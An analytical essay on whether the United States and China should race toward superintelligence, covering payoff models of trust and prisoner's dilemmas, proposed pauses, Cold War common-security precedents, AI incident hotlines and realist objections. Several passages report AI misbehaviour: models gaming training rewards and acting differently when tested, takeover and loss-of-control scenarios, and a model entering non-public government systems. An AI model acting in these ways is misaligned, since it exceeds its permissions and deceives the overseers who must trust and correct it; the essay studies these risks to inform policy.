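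The first danger is war, because a decisive advantage would have to include the power to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. China or Russia would see an American project with that aim as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. The United States would be safe from such an attack if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race. It could try to build the system in secret, but a project of that size would use too much electricity and too many chips to hide. China might choose not to attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the work, but that would give it more reason to attack.

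A system able to overpower the armies of the great powers could also overpower the country that built it. Countries racing to build such a system expect a decisive advantage, which AI gives only if it improves too fast for rivals to follow. That speed makes loss of control more likely, because it leaves little time to develop methods of control, and some methods that worked on earlier systems may fail on much stronger ones. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

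If the builders do keep control, whoever runs the project gains the same advantage over fellow citizens that the country gains over China. A company, a project leader or a group of security officials could carry out a coup far more easily than anyone could today. Racers who want to defend liberal democracy would also build the system quickly and in secret, without the public scrutiny that might prevent such a coup.

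A country has to survive all three dangers to have a victory worth having. If it had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each one after surviving those before it, its chance of surviving all three would be only 51 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only for fear of holding back alone. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each country if both hold back, 2 for a country that races alone, 1 for each if both race, and 0 for a country that holds back alone. With these numbers, a country does better on average by holding back whenever the chance that the other is also holding back is above one in nine. That is why they think even far from perfect inspections could support an agreement.

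The argument is strongest against people who accept its premises in full, as Aschenbrenner seems to. It mostly does not apply to Anthropic's weaker case for a lead, which involves no finish line or sudden dominance. A gradual American advantage would give China less reason to attack and leave more time to correct mistakes. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

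### Dangers that would remain after alignment

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin by granting the racers' premises, but they count more ways for AI development to end badly:

- Misaligned AGI takes over.
- A person or small group uses well-controlled AGI to dominate the world.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes disrupt one social system after another until society collapses beyond recovery.
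- People gradually hand power to obedient AI systems because those who do so outcompete those who don't.

If each of these had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 23 per cent. Solving alignment would remove the first and lower that chance to about 19 per cent. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to create and which a faster computer cannot produce alone. Solving alignment may even make the second more likely, because a would-be dictator has more use for a system that obeys.

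Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers learn most from the latest models, so a slowdown would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that researchers need capable models to study. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. Much safety research also tests whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind.

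They doubt that winning the race is worth as much as racers think. A country at "capability level 30" might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. To gain a large enough lead, it would have to stop its rival from stealing its models. They reported in 2025 that AI companies had reached only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale.

They use four versions of a payoff table to show the effect of these arguments. The figures below rate how good each outcome is for one country.

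| Outcome | As racers see it | Counting the dangers of a race | Doubting decisive advantage | Adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first version of the table is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a trust dilemma. The decisive change is the final one, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Without it, a country does at least as well by racing, whatever its rival does. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the benefits of cooperation, and advocates of racing doubt that China and the United States can cooperate well enough to get them. However, the table overstates the payoff for racing alone, because it doesn't subtract the risk that a country loses control of its own system.

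Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the size of the numbers affects how much trust is necessary. On their final figures, a country should hold back only if it sees more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. On Katzke and Futerman's figures, the threshold is one in nine.

Rendall and colleagues describe three kinds of danger in racing: the United States could lose, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. Losing the race would be a danger even to someone who cares only about beating China. On war, they add that nobody can count AI capabilities as inspectors count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win. Automated weapons would also shorten the time for decisions. And if many developers each judge for themselves what is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. They see some hope in the same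 reasoning, because a single state that solved alignment and published the solution could make everyone safer.

### Two pictures of success

Arguments against racing do not show what people should do instead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. Under this agreement, people could keep using today's safe systems.

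In July 2026, the AI Futures Project went further and described a way out of the pause. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* runs year by year to 2040, when the first superintelligence arrives, ten years later than it otherwise would have. The project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

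Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains the steps. The United States and China put almost all advanced chips into data centres that each can inspect. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the greatest human experts, which guards and monitors can still contain, and have those systems work on alignment for several years. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over things such as nuclear weapons, while elected or party leaders continue to make policy. No one builds a superintelligence until after this handover.

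The plan also takes account of the risks of waiting. A deal between rivals can collapse, as the New START nuclear weapons treaty did when it expired in 2026. The plan's designers estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using those chips could become dangerous after a decade or more. Better hardware would eventually let people build dangerous systems in small laboratories. These are state risks, which build up over time, so they limit how long anyone should wait before taking the step.

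The United States and China are still rivals in the scenario. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese one by 100 per cent, after ten years the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start, and the United States could crush China. The two governments therefore confine the fastest growth to zones that both can monitor. China accepts the deal partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. An American who wants to win would see the tie as a concession, but it might come with cures for cancer and a yearly payment to every citizen that starts at $25,000 in 2033. The scenario also assumes, as a premise rather than a prediction, that the American government makes only good decisions.

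William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes a much shorter pause in "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion", which Forethought dates to January 2026. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Under his proposal, experts would use technical and economic measures to help them decide when one was beginning. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for a month at that point and hold an international convention. Any country that verifiably paused too could send delegates, who would draft treaties on AI, new weapons and the resources that new technology opened up, including those in space.

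MacAskill defines success as a fair and workable way of making the decisions that follow, whereas Plan A also specifies what most of those decisions should be. The convention would require less of the United States, which could spare the month only if its lead were clearly longer than that. A national lead is therefore useful even in a plan for escaping a shared danger. But the plan helps only if the explosion takes months or years, because the delegates would arrive too late if it took days. Since the threshold depends on expert judgement, the experts could also declare an explosion that never comes.

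### How strong the evidence is

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the evidence comes from the behaviour of current models and from expert opinion. Rendall and colleagues point to systems that knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training. They also note that some systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, which makes good test results less reassuring. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 per cent or more. That figure measures opinion, and AI could seek power without causing a disaster.

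*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's own models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but said the evidence might still support a rating of very low.

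Outsiders have begun to check such assessments. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the 2025 report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic shared with it in unredacted form (METR, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents the companies use internally. But if a model can tell when someone is testing it, outside reviewers have the same difficulty as the company that built it.

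Doubters can fairly point out that even Anthropic, which warns about the dangers of AI, rates the present risk from its own models as low. That rating is less reassuring about future models, because AI companies are working to make them far more capable. The safety of a model that cannot do much harm is weak evidence of how a far more capable one will behave. The August report covers only one company up to mid-July 2026, so it cannot settle whether a superintelligence would escape control.

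Some scholars doubt that superintelligence is worth planning for. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of, yet biological warfare is now a real risk. The example shows that unfamiliar things can be dangerous, but it gives no reason to think superintelligence will be. Other sceptics expect procurement and production to slow the effects of even brilliant ideas. If they are right, people will have more time to notice and correct misaligned systems, which weakens the case for an emergency pause. The case for racing is also weaker, because rivals would have time to catch up.

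### Who would control a joint project

A joint project could concentrate power just as a national one could. Katzke and Futerman's warning about coups applies to anyone who controls a superintelligence, including an international body. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments control the supply of advanced chips, and other countries join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". If the two governments agreed to act against a third country, or to help each other suppress opposition at home, nobody else would have the computing power to resist them.

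The plan has some protection against this. The two governments are rivals and inspect each other, private companies go on training the models, and everyone in the world can use them. One reader of the announcement doubted that the companies would stay independent, arguing that a government that believed in superintelligence would take them over, and one that did not would have no reason to make a deal with China. The plan's last protection is that aligned AI systems would refuse to help anyone use nuclear weapons in a coup, but that works only if people have judged correctly that the systems are aligned.

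MacAskill's convention would include more countries, though he expects the United States would probably still make the main decisions. One of the ten subjects he lists for it is how to protect democracy once governments no longer need human soldiers and police. The delegates would have a month to cover all ten unless they agreed to extend the pause.

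## Common security between rivals

In Plan A, the United States and China keep competing but let each other's inspectors into their data centres, because neither could otherwise tell whether the other was endangering it. Such an arrangement reflects an older doctrine called common security, which holds that a country cannot make itself safe by making its rival less safe, at least when either could destroy both. People who hold this view do not expect rivals to become friends, and they may still want their own side to be richer or more influential.

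### The Palme Commission

Olof Palme, a Swedish Social Democrat then between two terms as prime minister, led the international commission that made the phrase "common security" well known. It began work in 1980 with 14 members, most of them former politicians and diplomats. They included Cyrus Vance, who had been President Carter's secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, who ran the Soviet Union's main institute for studying the United States and advised Soviet leaders. In 1982 the commission published a joint report, *Common Security*.

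The members started from the principles that every nation has a right to security, that military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes, and that both sides need limits on their weapons. They also held that no country could become secure through military superiority, and that governments should not delay arms talks until they had settled their other quarrels. The Olof Palme International Center's *Common Security 2022* (2022), a successor report, quotes their central demand, that security rest on "a commitment to joint survival rather than a threat of mutual destruction".

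They proposed cuts in nuclear forces, a ban on anti-satellite weapons, universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the transfer of much military research to civilian uses. Their most controversial proposal was to remove battlefield nuclear weapons from a strip of Central Europe about 150 kilometres deep on each side of the border between the blocs. These short-range weapons were meant for use against advancing troops, who might overrun them within hours, so commanders would feel pressure to fire them early. Moving the weapons back would make both sides safer, even if neither trusted the other more.

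The Commission thought that the fear on which deterrence depends was itself a danger. Suppose a government faces a 4 per cent yearly chance of attack: 2 per cent from a rival that expects to win and 2 per cent from a rival that strikes because it is frightened. A new missile cuts the first risk to 1 per cent but doubles the second to 4 per cent. The total rises to 5 per cent, so the missile has made the government less safe. Strengthening its own missile silos would not have this effect, because it threatens nobody. The doctrine is therefore most useful as a reason to avoid weapons that look suited to a surprise attack, and it offers little help against a rival that acts from ambition alone.

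The Commission wanted negotiated limits that both sides would keep out of self-interest rather than goodwill. A country that disarms by itself, by contrast, has to hope that others will follow. Under the Commission's approach, a government had to believe that its adversary wanted to survive, which is much easier than believing that it means well.

### How much the report changed

At Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised not to seek military superiority. The only two countries that could have fought a large-scale nuclear war thus rejected the possibility of winning one, six years after Colin Gray had asked for a theory of victory in nuclear war.

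Hans Dahlgren, who worked for the Commission and later became a Swedish minister, gives its report some of the credit. In an interview quoted by the Olof Palme International Center, he recalls that Gorbachev cited common security in March 1986, and that Reagan and Gorbachev later talked about disarmament in almost the Commission's words. They came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons.

Dahlgren is hardly neutral, and the dates do not support the case. Reagan had used the famous sentence about nuclear war in a radio address in April 1982, the month the Commission finished its work, so he did not need the report to think of it. Gorbachev's reference to common security came four months after Geneva.

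The case that the idea influenced Soviet policy is stronger, because Arbatov gave it a direct route to Moscow. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1994 that Gorbachev's advisers got the idea from Western Social Democrats and arms-control specialists. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth answered several years later that Soviet economic decline explained most of the change, since the country could no longer afford the competition. Decline explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, but it explains less well why he was willing to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the 1987 intermediate-range forces treaty. A leader who believed that Soviet missiles had frightened western Europe into accepting American ones could see giving them up as a gain. Gorbachev had other reasons to retreat, and the Commission probably gave him a way to think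 about it.

Even the Olof Palme International Center accepts that governments never acted on most of the recommendations. The Soviet example may also make China wary of common security. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up their nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Americans tend to remember arms control as a success for both sides, but the Soviet Union collapsed four years after the 1987 treaty. Arms control did not cause the collapse, but a Chinese official who connects the two will ask what else an American offer of joint safety is meant to achieve.

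### Later uses of the phrase

The 2022 report widened common security to cover climate change, pandemics and inequality. The last of its six new principles is that new military technologies, including AI, should be regulated. Its recommendations include bans on autonomous weapons, on automated systems for commanding nuclear forces, and on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. The report explicitly applies common security to AI, but it treats AI as a weapon. Its recommendations do not address the danger that a laboratory might lose control of a system it had built for other purposes.

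In January 2022 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement from Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The next month Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons, which the Olof Palme International Center called a catastrophic breakdown in common security. A government can sincerely believe that nuclear war is unwinnable and still use other countries' fear of it to keep them out of a conventional war. If the same holds for AI, two governments could agree that losing control of it would ruin them both, and one could still exploit the other's caution.

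In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, an article about nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues for rebuilding relations among the great powers around common security. Lewis-Jones distinguishes "security with" a possible enemy from "security against" one, and argues that NATO provides "security against" to a larger group of friends while leaving Russia and China outside. Lewis-Jones cites a wargame about Taiwan in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. A wargame cannot give the real odds of such a war, but it is hard to call a way of keeping the peace secure if it fails this badly even occasionally.

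Lewis-Jones concedes that states will put humanity's survival first only if they come to see it as part of their own national security. They have not done so, according to the article, because nuclear weapons have become part of how the nuclear powers see themselves. For the same reason, a government that believes its country's greatness depends on leading in AI may find limits on AI hard to accept, even when they would make the country safer.

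China uses the phrase for its own purposes. Xi Jinping proposed a Global Security Initiative in April 2022, and its first commitment is to "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security". Its 2023 concept paper also calls for international governance of AI's security risks. The Initiative pairs common security with "indivisible security", the principle that no state should strengthen its own security at the expense of another's. As written, this is very close to what Palme's commission said. But Russia had used the same principle against NATO enlargement shortly before it invaded Ukraine, and China's complaints about military blocs are mainly about American alliances.

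Some Western governments are therefore wary of the phrase, because endorsing it might look like agreeing that their alliances are the problem. Their concern is reasonable, since Palme's commission asked both superpowers to limit their forces, while the Initiative sets no specific limits on China's forces. But China's support for the phrase does not make a hotline or an exchange of safety research a worse idea.

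### Sharing safety methods

Most American proposals for AI follow the logic of common security without using the term. In a typical example, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), a Washington think tank, calls safety a shared security interest even while technological competition continues. It recommends joint research, incident reporting and joint red-team testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It adds that the two countries could do all this without adopting the same laws.

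The best precedent is the American disclosure of permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. In December 1962 a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. A Soviet lock could stop a rogue officer from starting a war but would not help a Soviet leader who had decided to start one, so the United States gained safety from the disclosure and lost almost nothing.

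American officials were less willing to help when the details were sensitive. In the 1990s they reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks because they feared revealing too much about the design of American warheads. Explaining the general idea of a lock doesn't require discussing how the bomb works, but helping to install one does require knowing that.

Sharing a test that reveals when a model is deceiving its developers is less risky than sharing a training method that makes a model more obedient, because a rival's army or secret police could use the training method too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that gives away nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), but the safest information to share may also be the least useful.

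China and the United States test AI models for different things. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, explains that Chinese developers must ask a model thousands of sensitive political and social questions before its release, and that it must answer at least 90 per cent of them "correctly". An American government centre works with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to test for security risks. If officials from the two countries compare their methods, they may learn a good deal about each other's priorities before they learn anything about alignment.

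Researchers have been doing this for longer than governments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that has held 12 rounds since it began in 2019. Its main product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Private foundations pay for the dialogue, which helps explain why it survived a trade war, a pandemic and two changes of American president. Climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on leaders' support and shrank when they withdrew it.

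Li admits that the research has had little effect on policy. In Washington, the people who attend these dialogues seldom brief Congress on competition with China. In China, the researchers are closer to the state, which gives them more influence at home but makes foreigners wonder whose views they are hearing.

### A hotline and notice of incidents

A crisis line requires less trust than shared research does. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A 2024 proposal on the American site Lawfare describes two situations where an AI hotline might help. An American autonomous system could malfunction in the South China Sea, and the US military would want to tell China's that nobody had ordered its actions. Or China might notice an AI system from a third country accumulating money on the stock markets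 and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments might have only minutes to respond.

In the South China Sea case, the danger is that China will mistake an accident for an attack. Cold War hotlines addressed the same danger, and a phone call could clear up the misunderstanding. In the stock-market case, the attack is real and comes from a rogue system, not from either government. A phone call would only be a start, because the two governments would also need some way to stop the system.

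The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline and a defence telephone link. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, argues that these lack the speed, expertise, protocols and resilience needed for AI incidents. An officer who answers a military telephone may not know what it means for a model's weights to have escaped. Calls can also be refused, as when China's defence ministry declined one from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

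Deciding when to call is harder. A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Both sides knew what a detonation was. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who says that the United States and China, by contrast, have no shared criteria for which AI incidents they should report to each other and no common understanding of how to respond.

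OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, the American government would have had to decide whether the incident was serious, and the Chinese government whether to believe it was an accident.

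Reporting an incident also exposes what a government's AI systems can do and how poorly its companies control them. The government still has a good reason to report when the rival might otherwise retaliate by mistake. It has much less reason when a dangerous system misbehaves inside a laboratory and nobody outside notices, although the other country might learn the most from that warning.

### Joint red lines

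A red line is an agreement that certain systems or uses are unacceptable whoever builds them. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on five: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers.

Scientists can draw such lines more easily than governments can keep them. Two years later, Anthropic's Mythos model was at least very close to being able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, a capability the scientists wanted nobody to build. A government that had signed the Beijing statement would have had to stop the work or explain why the statement did not cover it. Stopping would also have kept the model from Firefox's developers and other cyber defenders.

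Governments have preferred limits on who makes decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up any models or chips, and neither had an obvious reason to let AI launch nuclear weapons without human approval. Limits are easiest to agree on when nobody wants to break them, but this agreement may still be useful if an arms race later makes automation tempting.

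### What governments have agreed

By the spring of 2026, the Trump administration was taking the shared dangers more seriously. Before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the use of AI as a weapon and runaway AI both needed the leaders' attention, according to Townhall. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, urged both sides to begin talks that week, arguing that there would never be a good time but that 2026 was much better than 2024. Officials suggested that the two governments might hold regular talks on AI risk, but The Next Web reported that the summit ended without a schedule, a working group or a signed text.

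In September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that the talks left out export controls on chips. This approach matches the Palme Commission's advice that governments keep arms talks separate from their other disputes. It also suited Washington, which could discuss safety without offering to relax the controls that China most resents.

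Trump and Xi approved the alert channel at their Washington summit later that month and set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it an "AI Dialogue", although the White House said both sides had agreed on the new name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about systems far more capable than people.

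Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November, EconoTimes also found that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit, but noted that analysts valued the new working groups as a possible way to keep disputes from escalating.

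In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models.

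Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. If both militaries apply it, this agreement goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a commander launches a drone swarm and reviews the results afterwards. Meanwhile, the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips, one of several strains that analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought would test the improvement in relations.

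This is more than many people expected. Li had warned in an essay earlier in the year that there might be no bilateral framework under Trump. But the two governments have announced no limit on how capable either country's AI may become. In that respect, the new channel resembles the hotline of 1963, which the superpowers used while they went on building missiles. Palme's commission thought limits on weapons were necessary for common security, and the closest equivalent for AI would be something like Plan A's shared ceiling on capabilities. Any ceiling would need inspectors who could detect cheating, and each government would have to accept that its rival might gain more from the deal.

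Other governments have tried to go further. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, so although the agreement could produce useful standards, it leaves the two main rivals no safer from each other.

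Singer expects that the two largest powers will have to lay the foundation for any global arrangement, because some measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, work only if every country adopts them. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. American support was unlikely. Four days earlier in Shenzhen, Xi had urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump had said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

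## Realist objections to treating AI risk as humanity's shared problem

Realists would have expected Trump's rejection of global AI rules in Shenzhen. Realism is the school of thought in international relations that explains world politics by states' search for security when no government stands above them. Realists call this condition anarchy, a term that doesn't imply disorder. A state under attack cannot call the police, so it has to protect itself and watch how strong its neighbours are, whatever they say about their intentions.

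Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, bases realism on five assumptions: the world has no central authority, states can use force, no state can be sure that another will not use force against it, states want to survive, and they act rationally. Even if none of them is aggressive, such states will fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain as much power as they can relative to others. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still describes great-power competition as endemic.

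Other realists are less gloomy. Taliaferro's *Security Seeking under Anarchy* distinguishes offensive realists, who think anarchy strongly favours expansion, from defensive realists, who think it does so only under some conditions, such as when attacking is easier than defending. An offensive realist expects any state that could gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI to try for it, while a defensive realist would first ask whether trying would make the state safer.

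Tinnirello (2019), in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applies offensive realism to AI. Tinnirello notes that calls for beneficial AI have become common, and cites Nick Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should serve all humanity and widely shared ideals. The principle doesn't specify who would build the system. If states build it, they will do so while fearing one another. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the point that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy. That state would become the world's first ruler, so states have equally strong reasons to seek such an advantage and to stop others from gaining it.

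### Humanity cannot act

Kenneth Waltz, who gave the theory its modern form, wrote in 1979 that global problems call for global solutions but that no global agency exists to provide them, and the need for one does not create it. He accepted that companies and international bodies have influence but insisted that "when the crunch comes, states remake the rules by which other actors operate", a line that Lieshout (1992) quotes in *Neo-institutional realism*.

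Only governments can send inspectors into a chip factory or shut a data centre, and each government answers to its own country. Scientists can write that humanity must slow AI down, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres can ask for a global framework within a year, but neither can withhold chips from a country that ignores them.

People who worry about AI catastrophe can accept all of this, because their case requires only that each government see loss of control as a threat to its own country, not that humanity act as one. Mearsheimer himself assumes that states want to survive, and no state becomes more likely to survive when its rival loses control of AI. Even a purely selfish American government should therefore want Chinese laboratories to be careful.

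The reply works only on governments that believe in the danger, and it treats each state as a single decision-maker. Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, criticises realists for relying on that simplification. It matters for AI because private companies build most of the leading systems. A company's investors keep the profits if a gamble succeeds, but everyone suffers if it ends in disaster, so a company may accept a risk that its own country should refuse.

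Keohane and Martin (1995), in a reply to Mearsheimer, argue that realists also underrate what states can do through institutions. They note that he had predicted NATO's decline once the Soviet threat was gone. NATO had 16 members when he made that prediction and has 32 now. A realist can reply that Russia became a new threat, but the alliance was there to meet it because its members had maintained it in the meantime. Keohane and Martin claim only that institutions sometimes matter, and that scholars should find out when.

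Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that states make weak rules for new technologies at first because nobody knows how large the risks are and because a few countries hold most of the capability and see mainly its benefits, while the rest see mainly its drawbacks. Both problems ease with time, but by then industries, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and the early rules limit what governments can agree on later. Rabitz finds this pattern in nuclear power and synthetic biology. The alert channel that Trump and Xi approved looks like another weak early rule, since there is no agreed list of incidents that would trigger it. If the pattern holds, governments that wait for clearer evidence of danger will find it easier to agree but harder to change what AI companies are doing.

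### Who gains more

Two states may both benefit from a deal and still fail to make it. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that anarchy discourages cooperation even between states with common interests, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. A state therefore cares about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its partner. Grieco put this into a formula, which Lieshout examines:

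U = V − k(W − V)

In this formula, U is how much the state values the deal, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies. In Lieshout's example, a state would gain 25 units and its partner 60, a gap of 35. If k is 1, the deal is worth 25 − 35 = −10 and the state refuses. If k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 24.5 = 0.5 and the state accepts.

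An agreed ceiling on AI capabilities would make both the United States and China safer, but it would also let China catch up. An American official who cares strongly about staying ahead of China might refuse it for that reason alone.

Lieshout objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state may dislike an ally gaining more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is certain destruction by a third country. Loss of control over AI could pose a similar threat. Suppose that without a deal each country faces a 20 per cent chance of losing 100 units, an expected loss of 20. A deal cuts the chance to 5 per cent, and China also gains 10 units by catching up. The United States is left with −5 and China with +5, so Grieco's formula values the deal at −5 − 10k. That is always negative, but it is better than −20 if k is below 1.5. If the deal only cut the risk to 15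 per cent, k would have to be below 0.5. A government that takes the danger seriously can therefore accept a rival's larger gain if the deal removes enough of the danger.

Mearsheimer himself accepted that concern about relative gains does not make cooperation impossible. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that this concern matters much less when there are more than two competitors, but advanced AI is close to a two-way contest. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. AI could be a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending largely on how much a competitor could gain by cheating.

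### What a cheat could win

The hardest realist objection to answer is the fear of cheating. A country that secretly kept training while its rival stopped might gain power over everyone. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains when such fears prevent cooperation. It begins with Rousseau's stag hunt, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will chase a rabbit first, and if he voices his doubt, he gives them a reason to doubt him.

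States also worry that a government that means to keep a promise cannot bind its successors, and that many things a government does for its own safety endanger others. The British navy, for example, protected the shipping Britain needed but could also seize Germany's trade and colonies.

Jervis concludes that cooperation becomes more likely when states gain more from it, when they gain less by cheating, when they lose less by being cheated, and when each expects the other to cooperate. He thinks the security dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose by being cheated. For example, after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could stay relaxed about trouble in Europe because the sea gave it time to react. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait for an aggressor to show itself, so it interfered in its neighbours' affairs.

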